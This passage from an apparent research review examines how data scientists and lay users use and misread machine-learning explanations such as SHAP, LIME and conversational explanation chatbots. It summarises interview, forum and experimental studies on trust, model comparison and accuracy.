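Kaur and colleagues call this kind of over-reliance "misuse". Two participants had the opposite problem, "disuse". One became sceptical because they could not understand how SHAP calculated its scores, and eventually wondered whether it was an interpretability tool at all. The participant had asked the right question, but the tool provided no way to follow it up.

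### Plausible stories about wrong charts

The same researchers then ran an online survey with the same data, models and tools. After they removed poor-quality responses, 197 people with machine-learning experience remained. About half saw the real explanations. The rest saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

People who saw the altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they paid some attention to the content. But they were no less confident in the explanations, no more likely to voice suspicions, and about as willing to deploy the model. One of them found that a college education, a full-time job and a spouse indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". This was plausible, but the chart was wrong about what the model relied on.

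Few participants accurately described the axis that showed each input's score. On charts that explained one prediction, 5.6% did, and on charts of the whole model, 1.9% did. This is a strict test, since someone can pick out the highest-scoring input without being able to define the score. But about half did not understand the axis at all, and many of them thought it showed the model's prediction or the correct answer.

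About two-thirds of the 197 participants rated the model as more ready than not for deployment, despite the planted faults and the age of the data. Many relied on experience and the performance figures. Others felt confident because there were clear charts. People who gave low ratings had often noticed the spike at 38 or wanted more tests, and one complained that there was "no overall test score".

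These ratings can't show that the tools made anyone more willing to deploy a bad model, because no group judged the model without a tool. People might have approved it just as readily based on its accuracy. The evidence for over-trust comes from what participants said and how little the altered charts changed their decisions.

People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts somewhat more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. They also tended to be less confident in the explanations and in the model. Kaur and colleagues call the links between experience and confidence strong, but the correlations are only −0.17 for the explanations and −0.27 for the model, so experience accounts for about 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence.

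The results are a reason for caution about the favourable Siemens ratings, which also measured confidence. Confidence has some use as a measure, since survey respondents who felt they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. But the eleven data scientists in the observed sessions were also confident, and they missed three-quarters of the faults in the data.

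### A similar study at a bank

For a master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) ran a similar study at the Dutch bank ING. Ten data scientists examined a model that predicted whether customers would repay a line of credit. Again, half used SHAP and half used a GAM. Baghele planted the same four faults and added outliers, which are extreme values that can distort a model.

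| Fault in the data | Census study: noticed by (of 11) | Bank study: noticed by (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in with the average | 4 | 9 |
| One category under several names | 1 | 1 |
| Same information in two inputs | 3 | 2 |
| Numbers sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 | 1 |
| Outliers | – | 1 |

Nearly everyone at the bank noticed the spike from the filled-in values. One reason may be that Baghele asked participants to think aloud, so passing remarks counted. The other faults went unnoticed about as often as in the census study. They are harder to see because they do not produce an odd shape on a chart. If two inputs hold the same information, for instance, each looks less important than it should, and a data scientist has to know the data to suspect anything.

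Baghele found disuse in five participants and misuse in three, and concludes that misuse was less of a problem than in the census study. This comparison is unreliable because the two studies used the terms differently. One of Baghele's participants called the spike "interesting", did not pursue it, and then gave the explanation the highest rating for both how well they understood it and how reasonable they found it. Baghele counts this as disuse because the participant noticed the problem but did not use the tool to investigate. Kaur and colleagues might well have called it misuse. Baghele also analysed the sessions alone, so nobody else checked these judgements.

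The clearest difference is in willingness to deploy the model, which averaged only 2.85 out of 7 at the bank. Participants' reasons included low accuracy, unclear explanations and no information on how the inputs were correlated. Some also wanted to ask the business side whether the explanations made sense. Bank employees may be more cautious than other data scientists, but they were also judging a different model. Since they named its accuracy as a reason for rejecting it, the study does not show that better explanations would have changed their minds.

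### Explanations for colleagues

In these two studies, each data scientist worked alone. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners, mostly data scientists or machine-learning engineers, from 20 companies, who described a more social process. A data scientist might discuss the choice of inputs with a business analyst before training, show test results to a doctor, and later justify the model to an auditor. One interviewee said that interpretability "is about communication between people, not necessarily just about person and model".

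Nearly all the interviewees wanted to trust their own models, but many said that persuading other people often came first. A data scientist in finance had spent years giving auditors and lawyers plots and other information they could pass on to their superiors. As they came to trust the data scientist's work, they gave the team more freedom to choose models and required less monitoring. This benefited the team, but whether it also benefited the bank's customers depends on whether the plots enabled the auditors to find faults.

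Some interviewees suggested that including any explanation at all reassured people, because it showed that somebody had taken care. Some survey participants similarly took clear charts as a reason to deploy a model, but in the interviewees' account the data scientist benefits from the effect.

*Trust in Data Science* describes how this persuasion works in a meeting. One of its authors spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist at a large e-commerce company. The team trying to predict which customers would cancel presented its results to two business analysts, along with a list of the inputs that mattered most to the models. Within minutes, both analysts called the results useful. They had not looked at any customer accounts, and accuracy came up once in an hour. The list convinced them because it contained things they already considered important.

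One of the analysts then asked why an input that the business thought important was not in the top ten. The project manager replied that the business might already be paying attention to it, so that it no longer distinguished the customers who left from those who stayed. This is possible, but if the team treats an expected input as confirmation and a missing one as a discovery, no list could show that the model is wrong. One of the team's two models used two years of monthly records, so the team could have tested the manager's idea by training that model on the early months to see whether the missing input had mattered more then.

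In another project at the company, a data scientist built a neural network to predict which car-loan applicants had credit scores above 500, the level at which lenders were likely to accept them. The business team received performance figures and a description of the algorithm, but wanted to know why the model made particular decisions. The data scientist could not tell them and thought it "not that important", and the business team would not agree even to a pilot test.

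The head of data science had hoped that a pilot would make up for the lack of an explanation. This was sensible, because a trial with real lenders would have shown more directly whether the predictions were useful. It would also have exposed a weakness in the performance figure. The model was right about 76% of the people it placed above 500, but only after the data scientist had deleted everyone with a recorded score between 476 and 525, who were the closest to the threshold and the hardest to predict. A description of how the data scientist had prepared the data would have revealed this deletion, which an explanation of individual predictions could not have done.

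### Comparing beliefs about a model

Explanations also help people find out where they disagree. According to Hong and colleagues, data scientists often compare a model's behaviour with what a domain expert expects, and then have to decide which is wrong. One consultant called a client's false expectations "superstition". In other cases, the expert knew something that was missing from the data, or noticed an incorrectly recorded input.

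One interviewee's team made this comparison systematically. They asked people how an input should affect the result, then built that expectation into the model as a constraint. For example, the team could guarantee that a higher grade average would never count against an applicant. People found such a guarantee easier to trust than a description of how the model worked. If the constraint made the model much less accurate, the team knew that the data did not match the expectation, but the interviewee lacked good tools for finding out why.

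This uses expert knowledge more carefully than checking that a list of inputs looks familiar, because the expert commits to an expectation before seeing the result. That makes it harder to invent a reason for whatever the model does. A data scientist or factory engineer could do the same with the Siemens diagrams if, before seeing the test results, they recorded which defects and conditions they expect to be difficult.

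### Accepting a model that somebody else built

AutoML software gives a data scientist a finished model, as the Siemens team's imagined system would. Participants in the census and bank studies were in a similar position because the researchers had already trained the models. Their requests are therefore some guide to what data scientists want to know before they accept a machine-built model.

Much of what practitioners wanted to know was about the model or its data rather than individual predictions. In the census survey, people asked for an overall test score, a confidence interval and more thorough tests. The bank's data scientists wanted to know what the inputs meant and how they were correlated. Some asked whether raising an input always moved the prediction in the same direction, or wanted to see the cases most similar to a given one. One worried that the model fitted its training data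 too closely and would do worse on new data. The revised Siemens diagram for selecting a model covers some of these questions and requests.

The planted faults are also relevant to AutoML, because they come from preparing data, which AutoML software can do automatically. A program that fills in missing ages with the average could create the spike at 38 without anybody deciding to do so. In the census study, seven of eleven data scientists did not question the spike on the chart. A sentence saying that the software had filled in the ages of 10% of high earners would have been much harder to miss. This is a good reason to explain what the system did to the data, which two Siemens participants requested, as well as how the resulting model behaves.

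Each participant in these studies saw only one model, so the studies cannot show what people need from a ranked list of candidate models. Hong and colleagues' interviews are more useful here, because comparing models was one of the tasks their interviewees mentioned most often. They compared versions with different settings, inputs or training data, and compared a new model with the one already in service. Several kept the data the same so that they could attribute any difference to the change they had made.

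The interviewees had no established method for comparing models and found existing tools of little help. They wanted to know more than which model scored higher. Someone replacing a model needs to know which cases the new model gets wrong that the old one got right, because colleagues may have learned to work around the old errors and will not expect the new ones.

### The five intents in everyday work

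The table compares the purposes that practitioners mentioned with the Siemens list. The survey counts are from Moshkovitz and colleagues' 34 respondents.

| Purpose | Survey | Also described by | Closest intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about the data | 20 | Hong and colleagues | None |
| Gain or win trust | 20 | Hong and colleagues; *Trust in Data Science* | Trust |
| Debug or improve a model | 18 | Hong and colleagues | Reason, in part |
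| Comply with regulations | 3 | Hong and colleagues | None |
| Compare models | – | Hong and colleagues | Comparison |
| Communicate with colleagues | – | Hong and colleagues; Kareem and colleagues; *Trust in Data Science* | None |

How often people mention compliance depends on who is asked. Only three people in the mostly academic survey mentioned it, but a large share of Hong and colleagues' interviewees did, and several of them worked in banks and hospitals. Whether compliance belongs on a list of what data scientists need from explanations depends on the industry. A factory that inspects circuit boards may have customers who demand records, but it does not have to justify its decisions to the people being judged, because it is judging products.

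Debugging is a more serious omission. In the Siemens maintenance task, the imagined system does the debugging itself, and the data scientist only has to judge the recommended repair. If the system has found the right cause, the reason intent is enough. If it hasn't, the data scientist needs information that helps find another cause, and an explanation of how the system ranked its suggestions doesn't provide that. The fault may also lie outside the model. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees described the "grueling" work of finding out whether a problem came from the model or from the software around it, and then finding the right person to fix it. This supports adding an intent for improving the outcome, which the question banks also showed to be missing.

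Learning about the data can mean finding errors such as the filled-in ages, which is part of debugging, or learning about whatever the data describes. Hong and colleagues interviewed people who had built models mainly for the second purpose, including one who wanted to know what made users return to a social media service and cared less about accurate predictions. The Siemens team had reason to leave this purpose out, because its task was to put a working model into service. But engineers can also learn about a factory from a model built for use there. If the model's predictions turn out to depend on solder paste viscosity, an engineer might investigate whether the paste is causing defects, which could be more useful than improving the model.

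Communication seems worth treating as a separate intent, not just a matter of audience, because the answer often has to change when data scientists pass it on. An auditor who asks why the system chose a model has the same question as the data scientist but may need a different answer. The business analysts at the e-commerce company cared about familiar inputs, while the data scientists argued over different kinds of error. Many of Hong and colleagues' interviewees found it hard to judge what their colleagues did not know. In the Siemens study, one participant wanted data scientists to discuss repairs with somebody who knows the factory. A designer who considers only the data scientist's own understanding would have no reason to support that conversation.

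These studies give the trust intent more support than the question banks do, because practitioners regularly name trust as a purpose of explanations. But they often mean winning other people's trust, which a misleading explanation can also do. The auditors and business analysts would have benefited more from an explanation that helped them decide whether to trust the model.

Accuracy matters more in these studies than its last place in the Siemens ranking suggests. Data scientists in the census survey cited performance figures when they approved the model, and those at the bank cited low accuracy when they rejected theirs. Practitioners relied less on explanations to judge how a model would perform in the future. The e-commerce team wanted pilot tests, and a doctor who worked on hospital models told Hong and colleagues that engineers first ask how to test a new model and keep checking that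 it works.

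## Questions people put to explanation systems and forums

Interviews and surveys record what people remember or say they want, while forum posts and chat logs record what they asked when they wanted an answer, without prompting from a researcher. But somebody may still need the answer to a question that is missing from a log, because people mostly ask what they think a forum or system can answer. Few would ask a chatbot about who labelled the training data if they assumed it didn't know. A data scientist also has no reason to ask a chatbot for an error rate they can calculate with one line of code.

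The most common questions aren't always the most important. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) presents 1,893 questions that 100 people had for household robots. Relatively few were about how a robot would handle difficult situations, but participants ranked these questions as the most important.

### Posts on Stack Exchange

Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the black box*, analysed 999 questions about explainable AI from three Stack Exchange forums: Stack Overflow, Data Science and Artificial Intelligence. To find the questions, they started with the tags of five popular explanation tools, including SHAP and LIME, and two general tags for explainable AI, then added tags that often appeared alongside these, for a total of 17.

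A topic model, which groups texts that use similar words, sorted the posts into 10 topics. Two of the researchers separately read the most common questions in each topic and proposed names for it. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then read a sample of 278 posts to divide the topics into 40 sub-topics, and grouped the topics into six categories.

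| Category | Share of posts | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting | 38.1% | Why won't this tool run with my model? |
| Feature interpretation | 20.2% | Why do SHAP and the model's own importance scores disagree? |
| Visualisation | 14.3% | How do I enlarge the font on this plot? |
| Model analysis | 13.8% | How should I encode categories if I want to explain the model? |
| Concepts and applications | 7.1% | How do "explainable" and "interpretable" differ? |
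| Data management | 6.4% | Why is LIME so slow on my large data set? |

The troubleshooting and visualisation topics, which cover getting a tool to run and its charts to look right, make up 52% of the posts. The two largest sub-topics were errors when running a tool and the styling of plots, with 8.7% each. Only about 27% of posts were about what feature scores mean or how to interpret neural networks. The split is rough because some posts about errors also involve a misunderstanding of the method.

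The researchers also sorted the sampled posts by type of question. About 60% were "how" questions, 21% "why" and 16% "what". These words mean something different in the posts than in the question banks. In one "why" post, a user asked why LIME showed different probabilities from the model it was supposed to explain. The user doubted LIME, so an explanation of the model's prediction would not have helped.

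The data favours problems with tools because most of the 17 tags the researchers used to find posts are names of tools or methods. It would not include a post asking why a model kept missing cracked joints if the post didn't mention an explanation tool. The figures therefore describe where people get stuck after choosing a tool, not what data scientists in general want to know about their models. The posts also go back to 2015, and a data scientist with an installation error today might well ask an AI assistant instead.

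Some questions were much harder to resolve than others. Askers on Stack Exchange can mark an answer as accepted, and they did so for 39% of the questions about visualisation but only 14% of those about interpreting neural networks. Some questions may have no accepted answer because they were unclear or because the asker never came back. Still, it makes sense that people get better help with visualisation than with understanding what a neural network has learned.

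### Conversations about a model

Kuźba and Biecek (2020), in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, built a chatbot to see what people would ask about a model that predicted whether a passenger would have survived the sinking of the Titanic. Users described a passenger, often themselves, and could ask anything, even if the chatbot had no answer. The chatbot could show how much each input contributed to a prediction and how the prediction would change with, say, the passenger's age.

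Over two weeks, the researchers collected 621 relevant conversations with at least three user messages each. They counted how many conversations contained each type of question.

| Type of question | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Why? | 73 |
| What if? | 72 |
| What do you know about me? | 57 |
| Questions about the data | 54 |
| Which inputs matter? | 31 |
| How can I improve my chances? | 24 |
| Comparison of groups, such as ticket classes | 22 |
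| Who has the best chance? | 20 |
| Questions about the model itself, including its accuracy | 14 |
| Why do two passengers get different predictions? | 1 |

These counts add up to 368, so at least 253 of the 621 conversations contained none of these questions. The third most common question was the only one the chatbot suggested with a button, which shows how easily a system can influence what people ask.

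Only one person explicitly asked why two predictions differed, but others asked "what about Jack?" after seeing their own result, or entered several passengers and compared the predictions themselves. Counting only explicit contrastive questions would understate how much people compared predictions.

Most users came from the data science community, so of these records, this one comes closest to data scientists' own questions. But they were asking as passengers who wanted to know how to survive a shipwreck in 1912. They had no decision to make about the model, and therefore little reason to ask for a confusion matrix.

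Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, recorded questions from people who knew much less about AI. Forty participants, from fields such as business, psychology and biology, each talked to one of two chatbots about an explanation of an image classifier's prediction. They asked 358 questions, which the researchers sorted into three groups:

- 168 questions (47%) were about the explanation on the screen, such as what the colours in a SHAP image mean.
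- 103 (29%) went further, such as whether the heat-map method Grad-CAM works on a photograph with several animals.
- 87 (24%) were about general concepts, such as what a deep learning model is.

Data scientists would rarely need to ask the general questions, but they might well ask the others, since few people in the census survey could accurately describe the axis of an explanation chart.

Before and after the conversation, participants had to pick the most accurate of three models using only the models' explanations. This task resembles the Siemens comparison intent, but none of the published examples of participants' questions compare the models. The chat screen showed an explanation from only one model and invited questions about it. If it had shown all three, participants might have asked why the heat maps differed.

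### From a sentence to an answer

*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) reports that 24 of 26 practitioners wanted a dialogue system so that they wouldn't have to learn commands, and that 17 wanted the system to choose the explanation for them. To do so, the system has to work out what the user means.

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early system of this kind. A doctor could ask TalkToModel, for example, what a diabetes model would predict for patients over 30 if their body mass index rose by 10.

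1. A language model translates the sentence into a small formal language. The translation here has three operations: keep the patients over 30, add 10 to their BMI, and predict.
2. The software runs these operations on the data and the model.
3. It inserts the results into a prewritten template. The reply is that the model now predicts diabetes for 69.9% of these patients. Without the change, the figure is 53.2%.
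4. If the doctor then asks which of them the model gets wrong, the software looks up the last filter, so "them" still means patients over 30.

The software blocks any translation that breaks the rules of the formal language, so every translation runs, but it can still be wrong. The best language model produced exactly the right translation for between 64% and 77% of test questions, depending on the data set. When a question needed a combination of operations that was missing from the training examples, this fell to between 24% and 51%. The formal language can express 30 of the 31 core questions from the question bank by Liao and colleagues, but the system may not recognise them.

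When a user asks which inputs matter, TalkToModel runs SHAP and several versions of LIME. It then adds random noise to the inputs each one ranks highest and keeps the explanation for which the noise changes the prediction most. The user doesn't have to choose a method, but also has no say in how the system defines "matter".

In a test with set questions, 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with machine-learning training used both TalkToModel and a conventional dashboard. Those with machine-learning training answered 94% of the questions with TalkToModel, all correctly. With the dashboard they answered 74% and got 62.5% of those right, which is less than half of all the questions. Yet only seven of the 13 said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard. One explained, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself".

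*SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced TalkToModel's translator, conversation rules and templates with a single language model that can call functions. A data scientist who has been looking at board 81, which an inspection model flagged, might ask, "What would have to change for it to pass?"

1. The language model determines whether the question needs a function. It can answer general questions directly.
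2. It selects one of 11 functions, in this case the one that finds changes leading to a different prediction.
3. It fills in what the function needs, which is the board and the desired result, "sound". It finds out from the conversation that "it" means board 81. If the conversation didn't contain this information, it would ask.
4. The function computes the counterfactual.
5. The language model puts the result into words.

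SimXAI selected the right function for 86% of 462 standalone questions. It scored slightly higher, 88% to 96%, in three tests on questions within conversations, but each test had only 26 to 40 questions. These figures aren't comparable with TalkToModel's, because TalkToModel was scored on getting every detail of the translation right and SimXAI only on its choice of function. In the last step, 6% to 9% of SimXAI's answers were not fully supported by the function's result, a problem that templates largely avoid.

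Thirty lay people then tried TalkToModel in its original form and with SimXAI as its conversational part. With SimXAI, 92% of their answers were correct, up from 59%, and they needed 1.3 chat turns for each correct answer, down from 2.7. The 59% is surprisingly low, since healthcare workers in the original study got 92% of their answers right with TalkToModel. One likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included questions that required follow-ups, which TalkToModel handles badly. In one of their examples, a user asked what would happen if a patient's glucose was 50, and then, "What if it was 105?", and TalkToModel set the BMI to 105 instead of the glucose.

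The 11 functions also limit what SimXAI can explain. They cover most categories of the question bank, but none compares candidate models, shows how a search ranked them or suggests how to improve a model. SimXAI would need new functions to tell a data scientist why a system recommended model B over model A. Nguyen and colleagues say these are easy to add. Without them, the language model might call the wrong function or give a plausible answer from its general knowledge.

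In both user studies and in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), the researchers supplied the questions. Such tests show whether people can get an answer, but not whether they would have thought of the question. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) points out that these tests also leave open whether conversation is better than other well-designed interfaces.

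### Explanations that cannot answer the question

Users can misread a correct explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studied what people do when an explanation lacks the information they want. The researchers interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit.

Each participant saw three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time. The first was feature attribution and the second a counterfactual. The third was a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the score would change if one input varied and the others stayed the same. For each explanation, participants answered the same four questions:

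- Which inputs affected the score most?
- Did a particular input raise or lower it?
- What would happen if that input increased?
- What could the applicant change to get a higher score?

None of the explanations could answer all four questions. Participants usually understood what an explanation did show, but when the answer wasn't there, they often invented one. All nine participants used the shape of the ICE curves to judge which inputs mattered most, and seven assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because people misread them unless they know hidden details of the method.

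Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes, and neither did an ordinary chatbot that chose an explanation for each question. One participant used the ICE curves to rank the inputs, saw that the attribution scores seemed to agree with the ranking, and concluded that this was a valid way to read the curves.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot, Explanation Navigator, that checks each question against a description of what the explanation on the screen can show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot says why, then runs a method that can answer it and shows the result.

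In an online experiment, 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI, practised on two applicants. One group saw only the explanation. A second had a chatbot that pointed out what the explanation could not show, and a third had the full Explanation Navigator. The chatbots were then switched off, and everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this.

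| Help during practice | Feature attribution | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Warning about what it cannot show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Warning and a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Participants who used Explanation Navigator also did better on the four questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. But they spent about six minutes longer on the study than people who saw only the explanation, and no group used an ordinary chatbot for comparison, so some of the improvement could come from extra practice. The test also covered misreadings that the researchers had already found in the interviews and built into the chatbot's descriptions, so the chatbot may be worse at catching new ones.

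During practice, the explanation on the screen could not answer 77.5% of the questions. This figure may overstate the limits of single explanations, because participants had to ask at least five questions about each applicant and may have run out of ones the explanation could answer. A language model also sorted the questions, and Xuan and colleagues treat the figure as exploratory.

Data scientists misread explanations too, but a warning of this kind would not have solved the main problem in the census study, which was that participants accepted the chart with a spike at age 38 without checking the data. The chart correctly showed what the model had learned.

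### Traces of the five intents

None of these records shows data scientists asking about a recommended model or repair. Both studies of people's questions to chatbots in 2025 and 2026 used participants with little knowledge of AI, and nobody knows how many of the forum users were data scientists. The Titanic chatbot probably attracted the most data scientists, but they asked about single predictions. The records are therefore more useful for finding intents that may be missing than for measuring how much data scientists value the existing ones.

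"Why" was the most common question to the Titanic chatbot, which fits the reason intent's first place in the Siemens ranking. Questions about accuracy and future performance were rare, but people who aren't going to use a model don't need to know either. The "what if" questions were about one passenger, not about how well the model would work in future. For household robots, people ranked rare questions about difficult situations highest, so rarity is a poor reason to drop the accuracy or prediction intent. Each chatbot conversation was about a single model, so these records provide almost no evidence about comparing candidate models.

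The published examples include no direct question about whether to trust a model, but some of Zhang and colleagues' participants asked whether Grad-CAM could be wrong and what SHAP's limitations were. The forum user who doubted LIME's probabilities had the same concern. It appears in Winikoff and colleagues' checklist as the "veracity" question. The Siemens trust intent covers only trust in the outcome, so it excludes this question.

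More than half of the forum posts fit none of the five intents. This is not evidence that an intent is missing from the list, because a post may not mention its writer's purpose. Someone who can't install SHAP, for example, may ask for help without saying what they want to use it for.

The records add to the evidence for an intent to improve the outcome. More Titanic conversations included a question about improving the passenger's chances than one about the model itself. Among people who saw feature attribution in the Explanation Navigator experiment, the most common question it could not answer was what the applicant should change. These people wanted a better result without changing the model. On Stack Exchange, 7% of posts were about improving the model itself, including how to encode inputs and make predictions fairer. Accepted answers to these posts typically took 40 hours, the longest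 wait of any topic.

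## Experiments on whether explanations serve each intent

Interviews and question logs can show what people want to know, but testing whether an explanation helps them takes an experiment. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, recommend giving everyone the same task and the model's output, but withholding the explanation from a randomly chosen group. If that group didn't see the output either, a benefit from the output could be mistaken for a benefit from the explanation. They also suggest measuring how well people and the model each do alone. If the model alone does best, it may be better to automate the task, even if the explanation helped people.

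The experiments below measure abilities that resemble the five Siemens intents, although none of the experiments was designed around those intents. Nearly all of them test explanations of a model's predictions, not of a recommended model or repair. Most were done before 2025 with older models, but people's ability to read a heat map has probably changed less than the models have.

### Reason: understanding what a model relies on

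For the reason intent, researchers usually test understanding. Participants see what a system did, with or without an explanation, and then answer questions about how it works. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, ran an early experiment of this kind with more than 200 people. Participants who were told why the system had done something understood it better and trusted it more. Those who were told why it had not done something else understood it less well, but still performed adequately. So people don't necessarily learn most from an answer that states the contrast, even if most why-questions imply one.

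It is harder to notice that a complex model relies on something irrelevant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested this in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, by deliberately building a bad classifier. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and it learned to call any animal on snow a wolf. They then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 suggested it might be using the snow. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only three still trusted it, and 25 mentioned the snow.

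The experiment had no control group that was asked twice without seeing explanations. Almost half the students had already suspected the snow, and some of the others might have thought of it when asked again.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a stricter test. They used models whose faults they could verify:

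1. They chose a cue with no real connection to the task, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.
2. They added the cue to training images of one class only and trained a model on the result.
3. They took images that had no cue and that the model assigned to some other class, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the class that had carried it in training. This share is the "spurious score". For a model *f* and a cue *c* tied to class *j*, it is P[*f*(*x* + *c*) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j*].
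4. They called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all of them.

200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some saw only its predictions. Others saw heat maps, the most influential training examples, or scores for how much the model relied on particular concepts, such as stripes. The researchers warned some participants, but not others, that the model might rely on a spurious cue.

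Only the concept scores helped people detect the fault, and only when people had received the warning and the cue was visible. Somebody has to name a concept before its score can be computed, so this method works best for people who already have a suspicion.

The wolf experiment was easier because the snow was easy to see and the researchers asked the students directly how the classifier told the animals apart. A data scientist deciding whether to deploy a model is more like the people who got no warning.

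Adebayo and colleagues also used software to compare the explanations. When the images did not contain the cue, the methods could not reliably separate spurious models from normal ones. Heat maps also produced false alarms, highlighting a cue that the model was ignoring. The researchers therefore advise using heat maps to check for a specific suspected cue, on images that contain it.

A data scientist who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can also calculate the spurious score without an explanation method. For example, if they suspect that an inspection model relies on a date stamp, they can add the stamp to photographs of boards that the model passes and count how many it then flags. This test is more direct than a heat map, but it doesn't reveal which cue to test.

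*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a way to measure how much an explanation depends on whether the model uses the cue. However, this measures a property of the explanation, and a person may not notice a difference that software can detect.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations tend to make people feel they understand a model better. The results were much less consistent when researchers tested people's actual understanding.

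Participants in a more recent study trained a model before examining it, which is closer to data scientists' work. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) recruited ten novices and ten machine-learning experts to use DashAI, software for building models without programming. Participants generated and interpreted three kinds of explanation: a ranking of the inputs, a curve showing how predictions vary with one input, and SHAP scores for a single case. At least 80% succeeded at each task. The experts were more critical of how complete and detailed the explanations were, although the overall difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.082).

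Participants succeeded in this study if they produced and analysed an explanation. They didn't have to find a fault, and all of them had explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations improved anyone's understanding.

### Comparison: choosing the better model

The best evidence for the comparison intent is another experiment from the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell whether an online post came from a discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism. One learned from the original posts, and the other from the same posts after the researchers had removed many of the features that would not carry over to other texts. The researchers then tested both classifiers on 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects.

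| Training data | Accuracy on posts from the same groups | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The first classifier had learned from coincidences in the training data. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Anyone who chose by the usual test score would have picked this classifier, even though it was almost 12 percentage points less accurate than the other on the web pages.

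Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion saw up to six posts with explanations from both classifiers side by side. Each explanation listed up to six words. The workers chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions with 100 people each, which differed in the explanation method and in how the researchers selected the posts. People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four. They did better with LIME than with a simpler method, and better when an algorithm chose posts to cover a wide range of important words than when the posts were chosen at random.

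This result is more relevant to the Siemens study than most, because participants chose between whole models. But every participant saw explanations, so the experiment can't show how many would have chosen correctly from the posts and predictions alone. Participants also didn't see the accuracy figures, whereas a data scientist would see 94.0% next to 88.6% and might well decide that the odd words mattered less than the score.

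The web pages revealed the problem more clearly than any explanation could, but someone had to collect them and label each by subject. Reading six explained posts takes much less work, so a data scientist could use the explanations to decide whether a second test set is worth collecting.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a version with simulated users. They created pairs of models whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% on the validation data, the examples available when choosing a model, but by at least 5% on the test data. Someone choosing from a ranked list of models could realistically face such a pair. LIME again helped pick the better model, but the simulated user recognised every misleading input that appeared in an explanation, which real users often fail to do, judging by the results of Adebayo and colleagues.

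Another experiment concerned improving a model, a purpose that the five intents leave out. Crowd workers, who needed no knowledge of machine learning, looked at explanations of the worse classifier and marked words it should ignore. The researchers retrained it without those words and showed the new explanations to other workers, for three rounds in total. Each chain of three people spent just under 11 minutes, and the resulting classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages.

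Researchers still test explanations by having people choose a model, as Zhang and colleagues did in their 2025 chatbot study. But choosing one of three image classifiers based on their explanations is very different from choosing among fourteen candidates using test results, simulations and a ranking rule.

### Accuracy: stated scores and observed results

Experiments on accuracy mostly test how performance figures change people's willingness to follow a model. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, had 1,994 crowd workers predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. For each of 40 dates, participants made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own.

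Some participants got no information about the model's accuracy. The others learned that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large data set. All four figures were true, because the researchers had trained four models that differed in overall accuracy but made identical predictions for the 40 dates. After 20 dates, participants found out their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

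People followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was higher. Before the feedback, stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction after initially disagreeing with it, compared with 1.4% after the feedback. Paying people ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

Two follow-up experiments varied the observed accuracy. In the first, with 757 new participants, people told that the model was 90% accurate still trusted it more than people told 60%, after both groups had seen it get everything right. There was no detectable difference after they had seen it get only 55% right. The last experiment, with 1,042 participants, widened the gap between the stated accuracies to 50% and 90%, and both stated and observed accuracy affected how often people followed the model.

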